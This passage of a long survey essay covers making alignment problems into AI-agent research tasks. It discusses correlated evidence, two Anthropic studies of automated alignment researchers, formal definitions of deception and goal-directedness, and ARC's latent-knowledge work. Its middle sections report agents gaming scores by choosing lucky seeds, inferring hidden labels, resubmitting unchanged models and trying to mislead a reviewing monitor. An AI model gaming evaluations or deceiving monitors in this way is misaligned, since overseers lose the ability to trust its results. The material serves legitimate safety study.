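Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming model would pass everything if it were. Each study can be exactly as informative as before, with a scheming model still passing it half the time. But a scheming model would now pass all ten about 10% of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming is

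$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

That is a hundred times higher, even though no single study contains a mistake. Ninety more studies that assume the same theory would leave the figure at 2.4%, but one more study of the same quality that doesn't assume the theory would cut the figure to 1.2%.

The same thing could happen in the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues would have a checking model debate each finished paper several times and accept it only if it passes every time. If each debate misses a false paper 20% of the time, five independent debates would all miss about one false paper in 3,000. But if the misses come from a bias the judges share, five debates may be no better than one.

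Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be worse when AI agents do the research, because the agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the model that rewarded them. Human reviewers also share biases, as do studies that use the same methods. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same tool, but others appear only across a group of papers and not in any single pair. Connections can also emerge suddenly, for example if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, undermining every paper that assumed it couldn't.

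To avoid this problem, people could base the verdict on a few key papers, but if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This task would be outcome-gradable and leave people less to check. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so if all of that research shares a false assumption, a good condensation will reproduce the false conclusions.

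UK AISI now lists the independence of evidence as a separate problem. It asks how anyone could tell in practice whether two pieces of evidence are independent, and whether methods such as debate could determine this. However, prover-estimator debate already relies on independent evidence to make its arguments stable.

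## Writing a measure of success: two experiments with AI researchers

Most of the problems on UK AISI's lists have no test that a program could use to score an answer. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies of problems that do have one. In each study, AI agents spent days trying to raise the score and raised it substantially. Both studies also report where the score differed from what the researchers wanted. Two of the April study's authors helped design the measure used in August.

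### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April, Wen and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 64.6% scores 0.23 and one at 79.4% scores 0.97. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0. To score well, the student has to disagree with the teacher where the teacher is wrong, which is what people would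 need from a model that knew more than they did.

Dividing by the gap makes datasets comparable, but it magnifies noise when the gap is small. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, and by 0.25 when the gap is 4 points. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a large gap, a teacher with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and a student with four billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). They also wanted a teacher that did better than chance, and models small enough to train in under two hours.

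They built three binary-labelled datasets. The model had to identify which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a maths problem was right, or whether a program was right. Each dataset had one part for training the teacher, one for training the student, and two for testing. The first test set resembled the training data. The second used different benchmarks for chat, competition problems for maths, and harder problems from the same collection for code. They also balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not score well by guessing that answers to hard problems were wrong.

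For baselines, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trains the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another only on the labels the teacher was confident about. A third elicits the student's own judgments without using labels. The fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The authors also tried prompting the strong model without training it, using a carefully refined prompt. That comparison takes little work and is worth copying, because a method that cannot beat it adds nothing to what prompting alone achieves. The best of the four tuned methods scored 0.23 on the chat data.

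Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different suggested starting direction, reached 0.97 within five days. Together they used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. This is a large improvement on existing methods, but the agents and the two researchers didn't work on equal terms. The researchers were tuning techniques that others had published, while the agents could invent their own and had the researchers' code to start from.

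The 0.97 also comes from test data that the agents had used heavily. They never saw the correct labels but could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was therefore no longer really held out.

The maths and code datasets gave a better test. The authors applied two of the agents' ideas to them, and could tune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much poorer for code.

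One of the agents' ideas did worse at production scale, when Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chat replies people found helpful. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. According to the full write-up, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well short of the best, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the result as a failure of the winning method and Anthropic's summary also calls it the agents' most effective one. The method decides how far to trust each of the teacher's labels, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one answer. On the production data the student barely preferred either, so the method had little to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues tried only one way of asking for the preference and suspect that a better one exists.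 The trial is therefore little evidence about the 0.97 method, which nobody has reported testing at that scale.

### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues found five kinds of gaming, none of which they had predicted. When they patched the environment, the agents gamed it in new ways. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it caught.

| What some agents did | Gap in the specification | Change that would close it |
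|---|---|---|
| On maths, chose whichever answer to a problem came up most often | The score counted correct labels, however the agent arrived at them | Include problems whose most common answer is wrong, and test the finished method on new datasets |
| On code, sorted programs by the model that had written them | The authors had balanced right and wrong by difficulty but not by source | Balance them within each source as well |
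| On code, ran the programs to see whether they worked | The task did not limit the evidence that a label could rest on | Say that labels may come only from the teacher and the student, and enforce it |
| Trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result | Every attempt received a score on the test data | Average over seeds that the evaluator picks, and keep a last test that nobody has used |
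| Worked out some hidden labels from the scores they got back | The evaluator scored predictions on a fixed set of questions that the agents held | Have agents submit a trained model, and score it on questions they never see |

The authors themselves recommend testing on new datasets, and the August study adopted whole-model submission. The other changes are ordinary experimental precautions.

The maths case is the least obvious, because taking a majority vote is a respectable technique elsewhere. It counts as gaming here only because the experiment stands in for problems that no model can solve, which are the ones that would need weak-to-strong supervision. The most common answer is probably right when models usually solve a problem, but on these harder problems it may be a mistake they share. The PGR does not reflect this difference, so a task writer who wants to exclude such methods has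 to turn the concern into a rule before the work starts.

Limiting the number of submissions is not a practical fix for the problems in the last two rows. Wen and colleagues found that it stopped the gaming only when they allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score. A limit reduces how often an agent can learn from the test data, but each score still reveals as much about that data. A limit of ten would also deprive honest agents of most of the feedback this kind of search needs.

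The second test in each dataset did not catch the shortcuts either. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on this test, even though its questions were meant to be different. This is likely because the answers were still produced in the same way. If the same kinds of model wrote the solutions to the harder programming problems, knowing which model wrote a program would still help. A test can therefore share an important flaw with the training data even when its questions differ in difficulty or topic.

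### Three jobs for benchmarks

The August study used different tests for different purposes. In its later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have agents try to raise the score on three to five benchmarks. Another benchmark stays hidden and tests whether the improvement carries over. The remaining three measure knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and are used only to reject methods that damage the model.

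The benchmarks that agents try to improve their scores on have to differ in subject, how their authors made the data, scoring or the form of the interaction. For example, jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful) can add a string of odd characters, ask the model to play a role, or reword the request. A defence that only recognises odd characters would fail against the other two.

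The hidden benchmark must test the same mechanism on different material. Some models, for example, lie under pressure, while others lie because someone told them to, and training that fixes the first problem may not fix the second. A good fix for lying under pressure might therefore fail a hidden benchmark that tested lying on instruction. But if the benchmark reused the same scenarios, a method could pass by fitting those scenarios. For some failures, Chen and colleagues found no separate benchmark and had to divide one in two, which is a weaker check. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, uses text-adventure games from the same collection the agents had been using to improve their scores.

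The closed fraction, the share of the available improvement that a method achieves on one benchmark, is PGR with different end points. It replaces the weak teacher with the untrained model and the ceiling with a perfect score. A perfect score is a less informative upper end, because the strong model has reached the ceiling in PGR with correct labels, but nobody knows whether a model with two billion parameters can get a perfect score on a sycophancy test. In the August version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. Those figures don't show on which problem the agents came closest to the best achievable score.

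The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, so one hard benchmark can keep it low. In the sycophancy run, the winning method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score of 26% or less implies that it closed under 10% on the third.

The geometric mean has a drawback that the paper does not discuss at length. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, which has 200 questions, and the untrained model gets half of those right. One more correct answer on the third benchmark closes 1% of its gap, and the overall score rises from 0 to 0.19. A second extra answer raises the score to 0.23, whereas closing another 1% of the gap on one of the strong benchmarks instead would raise it by less than 0.001. The measure encourages work on the weakest benchmark, as intended, but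 it also makes the overall score depend heavily on luck there.

### What the winning methods achieved

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For the final audit, Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI judge rates, from 1 to 10, the worst thing the target does in a conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

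The authors also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers chose. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The human ideas are a weak baseline, and the authors do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. An agent whose method scored zero could look up which benchmark was responsible and try again, about 150 times.

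Agents that optimized for only one benchmark achieved much less, because their gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. In one run, they worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2% on a second prompt injection test and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams of eight agents, with each team optimizing for a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

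Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the climb may not be worth much. For two failures, the authors took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard and audited each one 100 times with Petri, where a lower rating is safer:

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
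| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard delivered 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method, and a method with a barely positive score did worse than no training. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may be as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or that returns may be diminishing. They tested four methods for each of the two failures, which was too few to tell which explanation is right. Anyone using a score like this should periodically check whether further gains still show up on a test that nobody is optimizing for.

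### The price of a safer score

A model can look safer by becoming less useful. The three capability tests are only a loose check on this, and none measures whether the model refuses harmless requests. In the jailbreak experiment with single benchmarks, Chen and colleagues added a separate limit on such refusals. On one benchmark, the methods that broke the limit closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for the methods that stayed within it. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

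The problem became clearer when the authors had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Here the ordinary geometric mean was too strict. The untrained models already did well on most of the ten, so a method could easily fail to improve one of them and score zero. The authors therefore took the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share that had improved:

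$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{10}\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\Big)^{1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of behaviours that improved and $c_i$ is the fraction of the gap closed on each. A method that closes 20% of the gap on all ten scores 0.2. So does one that closes 50% on four and leaves the other six alone. Since the new formula no longer rules out paying for one improvement with harm elsewhere, the authors also rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse.

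They closed three other loopholes before the runs began. They required coherent answers, because a model that produces gibberish does no harm. They rejected models that showed more signs of noticing an audit, because a model that realises it is being audited may behave well only during the audit. They also rejected models that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original had.

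The limit on refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller model, in some cases along with another limit. The highest-scoring method for that model reached 48 out of 100 but was rejected for refusing too much, and the best accepted method scored 21.6. That method barely passed, because the low end of its confidence interval on a ten-point scale of unjustified refusal was 1.024, the highest value allowed. The winner for the larger model passed by 0.001. Agents trying to raise a score will use up whatever slack a limit leaves, so the limit has to be one that the task's writer would accept in the finished model.

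In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. They tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on a production model. But the agents were optimizing for their score on the audit, so it could not also serve as an independent check, as it had for the small models.

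### Cheating under tighter rules

The agents in August had fewer ways to cheat. They submitted trained models, never saw a test question, and could not read the hidden benchmark's files. The monitor checked their code before each run, and another model read the full record of each attempt afterwards to look for cheating. Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) that this second model flagged and a closer review confirmed. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Resubmission was the only kind of cheating that reached the top three on a leaderboard.

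The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The low figure also doesn't show that the new rules worked better than the old ones, since the problem and the agents' underlying model had changed too.

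### Rules for a success criterion

Taken together, the two studies support six rules.

1. State what an answer may draw on as well as what it must achieve. Every shortcut on maths and code satisfied the April criterion as written.
2. Use several tests that differ in how people made them, and combine them so that the worst result counts heavily.
3. Keep one test from which the agents never receive a score. Once someone has used it to choose between methods, find another for the final check.
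4. Before the run, list the cheap ways to score well and set a limit on each. In April, patches added afterwards led to new tricks.
5. Run the best methods again with fresh randomness before ranking them. In both studies, agents tried to profit from lucky scores.
6. Tune the baseline seriously, and report how many attempts lie behind the best result. A single untested idea and the best of 150 are not comparable.

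Following these rules takes more work than writing down a formula, and much of that work requires looking at data. Chen and colleagues read examples and model responses by hand, partly to check that a model that failed a benchmark was showing the bad behaviour and had not just misunderstood the question.

### Failures without a benchmark

All six rules depend on somebody already being able to recognise the failure. The hidden benchmarks and the Petri audits tested the same mechanisms that the agents were trying to fix, and the audit instructions named the behaviour to look for. These tests show that a fix for sycophancy works on unfamiliar examples of sycophancy. They could not reveal a new failure caused by the training unless it resembled one already on the list. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of something the study did not measure.

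Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their fixes survive the extensive further training that commercial models go through. Their approach depends on quick feedback, and a failure that appears only after a model has worked on its own for days would leave time for far fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

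Their revisions to their own paper reflect some of this caution. The August title said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In the August text, an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The later text refers only to evaluations fixed in advance, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade many of the answers.

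One of their suggestions for new failures is a system that turns a few examples into a realistic test. Agents may not yet be good at this without help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for other AI research agents. When the agent chose the subject and design itself, the benchmark was easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Opus 5 scored 66 on a benchmark about judging replies to peer reviewers, for which a person had written a detailed specification and selected the source material. When the agent had only a one-sentence instruction for that benchmark, Opus 5 scored 83. The 98 comes from a single run, and a hard benchmark is not necessarily valid. Still, the agent in this experiment needed a detailed specification from a person to build a demanding test.

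## Problems that ask for a definition

A benchmark for a failure needs a definition of that failure, and alignment researchers haven't agreed on definitions for several of the failures that worry them most. Some open problems therefore ask for a definition. UK AISI, for example, wants a formal definition of honesty, because debate currently aims at correct answers. Honesty seems to demand less than correctness, so a definition might let theorists prove their results with weaker assumptions about stability and computing resources. An agent could write fifty candidate definitions in an afternoon, but it is hard for the task writer to specify beforehand what would make one acceptable.

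### Conditions, cases and a rule for conflicts

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski wanted to define truth for formal languages, and he stated an adequacy condition, a requirement that any acceptable definition of a concept must meet. For every sentence of the language, the definition must imply a statement on the pattern of "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Tarski's condition suits a task specification unusually well because a proof can show whether a definition meets it.

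Few concepts have such a sharp test. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out four looser requirements for replacing a vague concept with an exact one: the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems) and simple. These requirements can conflict. The everyday word "fish" once included whales, but zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept supports more generalisations. Carnap approved of giving up some similarity for fruitfulness here, and he considered simplicity the least important requirement.

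A request for a definition becomes a task when the writer supplies three things:

- **Adequacy conditions.** For deception, one might be that a speaker who believes what it says is not deceiving anyone.
- **Clear cases and counter-cases.** These are short descriptions with the verdict attached, such as a poker bluff (deception) and a wrong weather forecast (not deception).
- **A rule for conflicts.** If no definition can meet every condition, the agent has to know which one to give up, or whether to report the conflict as its result.

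Researchers have graded definitions against such lists before. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) checks each formal definition for several elements, including an addressee, an intent to deceive and some evidence offered to the person deceived. It praises one definition for covering every notion of deception, but notes that the definition omits the evidence condition.

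Sometimes the best response to a conflict is to split the concept. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by "AI alignment": that a system reliably does what its developers want, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable system does not pursue undesirable goals in the world. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up helps people who want reliability, but people worried about an AI takeover may object because it also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. There may be no definition of "aligned" that satisfies both groups, even if an agent is told to find one.

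### Two definitions of deception

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each player observes and decides, and how the decisions affect each player's payoff. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition, under which a speaker deceives a target about a proposition if the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the speaker does not believe it.

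Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if it would have been content with another policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees its choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, but would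 get only 1 if it retreated and was attacked. When the signaller is weak, the opponent has a false belief, because it acts as though the signaller were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise. The signaller intends this, because if the opponent were going to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points.

The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on what it observed. Taken literally, the third part of the definition then implies that the signaller has no belief about its own strength, even though it has just observed it. Having no belief satisfies "does not believe it is strong", so the verdict is correct, but for an odd reason. An agent asked to improve the definition could try to fix this.

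Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying for language models so that a program can measure it at scale. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement. To find the belief, they ask the model a neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. They then question the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood. A language model extracts the claims from the answers given in the two settings, and a program compares them.

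The score does not check the answers for intent to mislead, which is part of Ren and colleagues' definition, because they built that intent into the situations. They also exclude deception by omission and kept clear role-play out of the dataset.

These choices matter in the following cases, where the verdicts come from applying each definition as written.

| Case | Ward's definition | MASK's comparison |
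|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake. A model believes a common myth and repeats it. | Not deception. The speaker believes it. | Not a lie. MASK records it as inaccurate. |
| Misleading truth. Asked whether a car has been in an accident, a seller's AI assistant, which knows of one, replies that the car passed its last inspection. The buyer infers that there was none and buys it. | Deception, if the assistant gave that reply to secure the sale. | Not a lie. The assistant never says that there was no accident. |
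| Role-played falsehood. In a story that the user asked for, the model plays a guard who says that a rotten bridge is safe. | Not deception. The user does not come to believe it. | A lie by the comparison alone, since the words contradict the belief. The dataset avoids such prompts. |

Both definitions handle the honest mistake correctly, as UK AISI's problem requires. MASK's definition misses the misleading truth, whereas *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) credits Ward's definition with allowing true statements and strategic omissions to count as deception. MASK's full definition gives the right answer on the story, but its score does not, because the program that computes the score omits the definition's intent clause.

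Role-play is harder to classify when there is an outside audience. Suppose a model is told to act as a company's spokesperson and writes a false press release. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether a model in this position is trying to deceive or just following an instruction to play a part. One of their examples comes from MASK. They also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so the model may be honest when it contradicts its earlier answer. Ren and colleagues anticipated this and avoided prompts that claim new evidence, but the writer of a prompt cannot always tell what a model will treat as evidence.

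Ward's definition also has a drawback, because applying it requires knowing each player's payoffs, the policies they could have followed and what they would have done with other information. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible situation in their two toy games, and they used the check during training to reject deceptive policies. The agents learned the best honest policy in both games. An older method, which trains the agent as if it could not influence the other player, failed in the second game, where the agent could score only by influencing the other player. Sahbane and colleagues warn that exhaustive checking might be intractable in larger problems. In Carnap's terms, Ward's definition is more similar to the ordinary concept, while MASK's has so far been easier to use on real models.

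### Counter-cases for deception

Ren and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their score measures something like honesty. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the score 83.6% of the time. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). A score that really measured knowledge would not fall as accuracy rose. Part of the fall could come from the scoring, though. A model without a consistent belief cannot lie under this definition, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more chances to lie.

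Another test is whether a definition matches what people call deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment and reports that it tracks human judgements of deception better than four earlier measures. Comparing a definition with human judgements directly checks Carnap's similarity requirement, but it also carries any confusion in the everyday use of "deception" over into the definition.

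Definitions of deception that ignore intention face a simple counterexample. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception as behaviour that produces false beliefs and benefits the system, regardless of intention. In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, imagines a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and will not admit it. Judged by the outcome alone, this is deception, although nothing in the system chose the false report for its effect on anyone.

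Shkolnikov addresses this by comparing two falsehoods. A model that traded can gain by denying it, while a model that did not trade gains nothing by confessing to it. If a model prefers only the falsehood that benefits it, the benefit is probably contributing to the choice. A stronger test varies how much there is to mislead the listener about and checks whether the preference changes. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour did not depend on what the listener knew, while some preferences for deception did.

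Smith and colleagues reach a similar condition from studies of animals. A dog that whines at the door to be let out, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit more than planning. They would label a model's behaviour as strategic deception only after testing it in closely related situations where the beliefs involved differ. This condition rules out the coins and the dog's habit, but it makes labelled examples hard to produce, and they argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence.

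### What counts as having a goal

Many worries about AI concern systems that pursue goals, so a definition of goal-directedness would help identify which systems those worries apply to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

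Kenton and colleagues' example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it counts as an agent. Their algorithms use experiments like this to work out which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

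A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater the same way even if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. The same holds for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent and the finished policy usually is not. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight about where simple agents get their goals. This result is awkward for a safety team, which has to decide about the finished policy.

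MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a goal predicts what a system does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Take a goal, written as a utility function $U$. For each level of success at $U$, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. Then pick the level whose predictions fit the actual behaviour best, and measure how much better they are than guessing:

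$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\pi'$ ranges over those most-random behaviours, $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns 80% to the cheese's side, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing evenly between the two options gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

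MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG meets three conditions. First, rescaling the utility function does not change MEG. Second, MEG is zero for purely random behaviour and highest for behaviour that is uniquely best or uniquely worst, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. Third, MEG is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect.

The rock shows what these three conditions leave out. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, and someone models size as a decision and blocking the pipe as the goal. A rock of that size is then uniquely optimal, and its MEG is log 10, or about 2.3, well above the mouse's. The formula allows this, though one can object that nobody should model a rock's size as a decision.

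| Condition | Kenton and colleagues | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes things that are useful by accident | Met | Not met, if someone models the accident as a decision |
| Allows for degrees | Not met | Met |
| Gives the same verdict however the researcher draws the system | Not met. Labelling some variables as "mechanisms" can change the verdict. | Partly met. It needs no such labels but depends on which variables the researcher includes. |
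| Can apply to a finished policy that no longer learns | Usually not met | Met |
| Is practical to compute | MacDermott and colleagues call it theoretical | Works in small grid worlds and may be intractable in large settings |

For language models, MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the goal can be any function of a model's output text, every deterministic model gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables gives about a system, and a low score as a lack of evidence. They also suggest that measuring MEG while changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

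Later definitions were designed to meet other conditions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. Suppose two mice each reach the cheese only 80% of the time, one because it sees badly and the other because it often doesn't try. MEG gives both a score of 0.19, while the 2025 measure gives the first mouse a full score and the second a lower one. Both are right about the mice, because MEG measures how strongly the behaviour points to a goal and the 2025 measure is of effort. If a task description uses "goal-directedness" without specifying which is meant, the result will answer one question or the other.

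By 2026 there were many such proposals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, and rates systems for purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this variety is a symptom of the lack of any objective measure of goal-directedness, since each measures only how well some formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because their measure is based on Daniel Dennett's view that one may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. The criticism implies that a task specification should say what the definition will be used for. For example, a task could ask for a definition of goal-directedness that predicts which models will resist a change to their instructions,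 and evidence could then show whether a proposed definition does so.

### Proposals that stand until someone breaks them

A task can also make progress on a vague concept without defining it. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, published its report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A thief might fool the cameras, and the AI might know this. People would like to train a reporter, an addition to the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can check its answers only in situations they understand. In those situations an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that says what a person watching the cameras would believe, so training might produce either.

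ARC treated the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes an AI the method could produce that would leave people with the wrong reporter. The breaker's story has to be plausible but need not be likely. The builder then revises, and a proposal stands until someone finds a counterexample. Ought's sample outputs about helping another model predict (the proposal) and hiding a code in the answers (the counterexample) make up one round.

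In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but none solved the problem.

The format lets people work on "what the AI knows" without a theory of knowledge, because everyone can agree on whether the diamond is still there. But a proposal may survive only because the breakers were weak. Somebody has to judge whether each counterexample is plausible, so a program can't score the game. And because one unlikely counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, the game can reject methods that would work on the systems people actually build. An agent can play either side, but if the same model plays both, the builder and the breaker may overlook the same things.

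### From a hope to a conjecture

In its later work, ARC turned a vague hope into a mathematical statement. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics usually has a reason. ARC hoped that, similarly, a surprising regularity in a neural network's behaviour always has an explanation that someone could check. If so, an overseer might notice when a familiar behaviour was happening for an unfamiliar reason, such as a picture of a diamond in front of a camera.

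To state this precisely, ARC replaced the network with a reversible circuit, which turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits and never sends two inputs to the same output. Call a circuit special if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about a thousand of them would too, and the chance that none did would be less than one in $10^{400}$. A special circuit therefore looks like an outrageous coincidence. The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a fast checking program $V$ such that

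- for every special circuit $C$, some short string $\pi$ makes $V(C, \pi)$ accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no string does.

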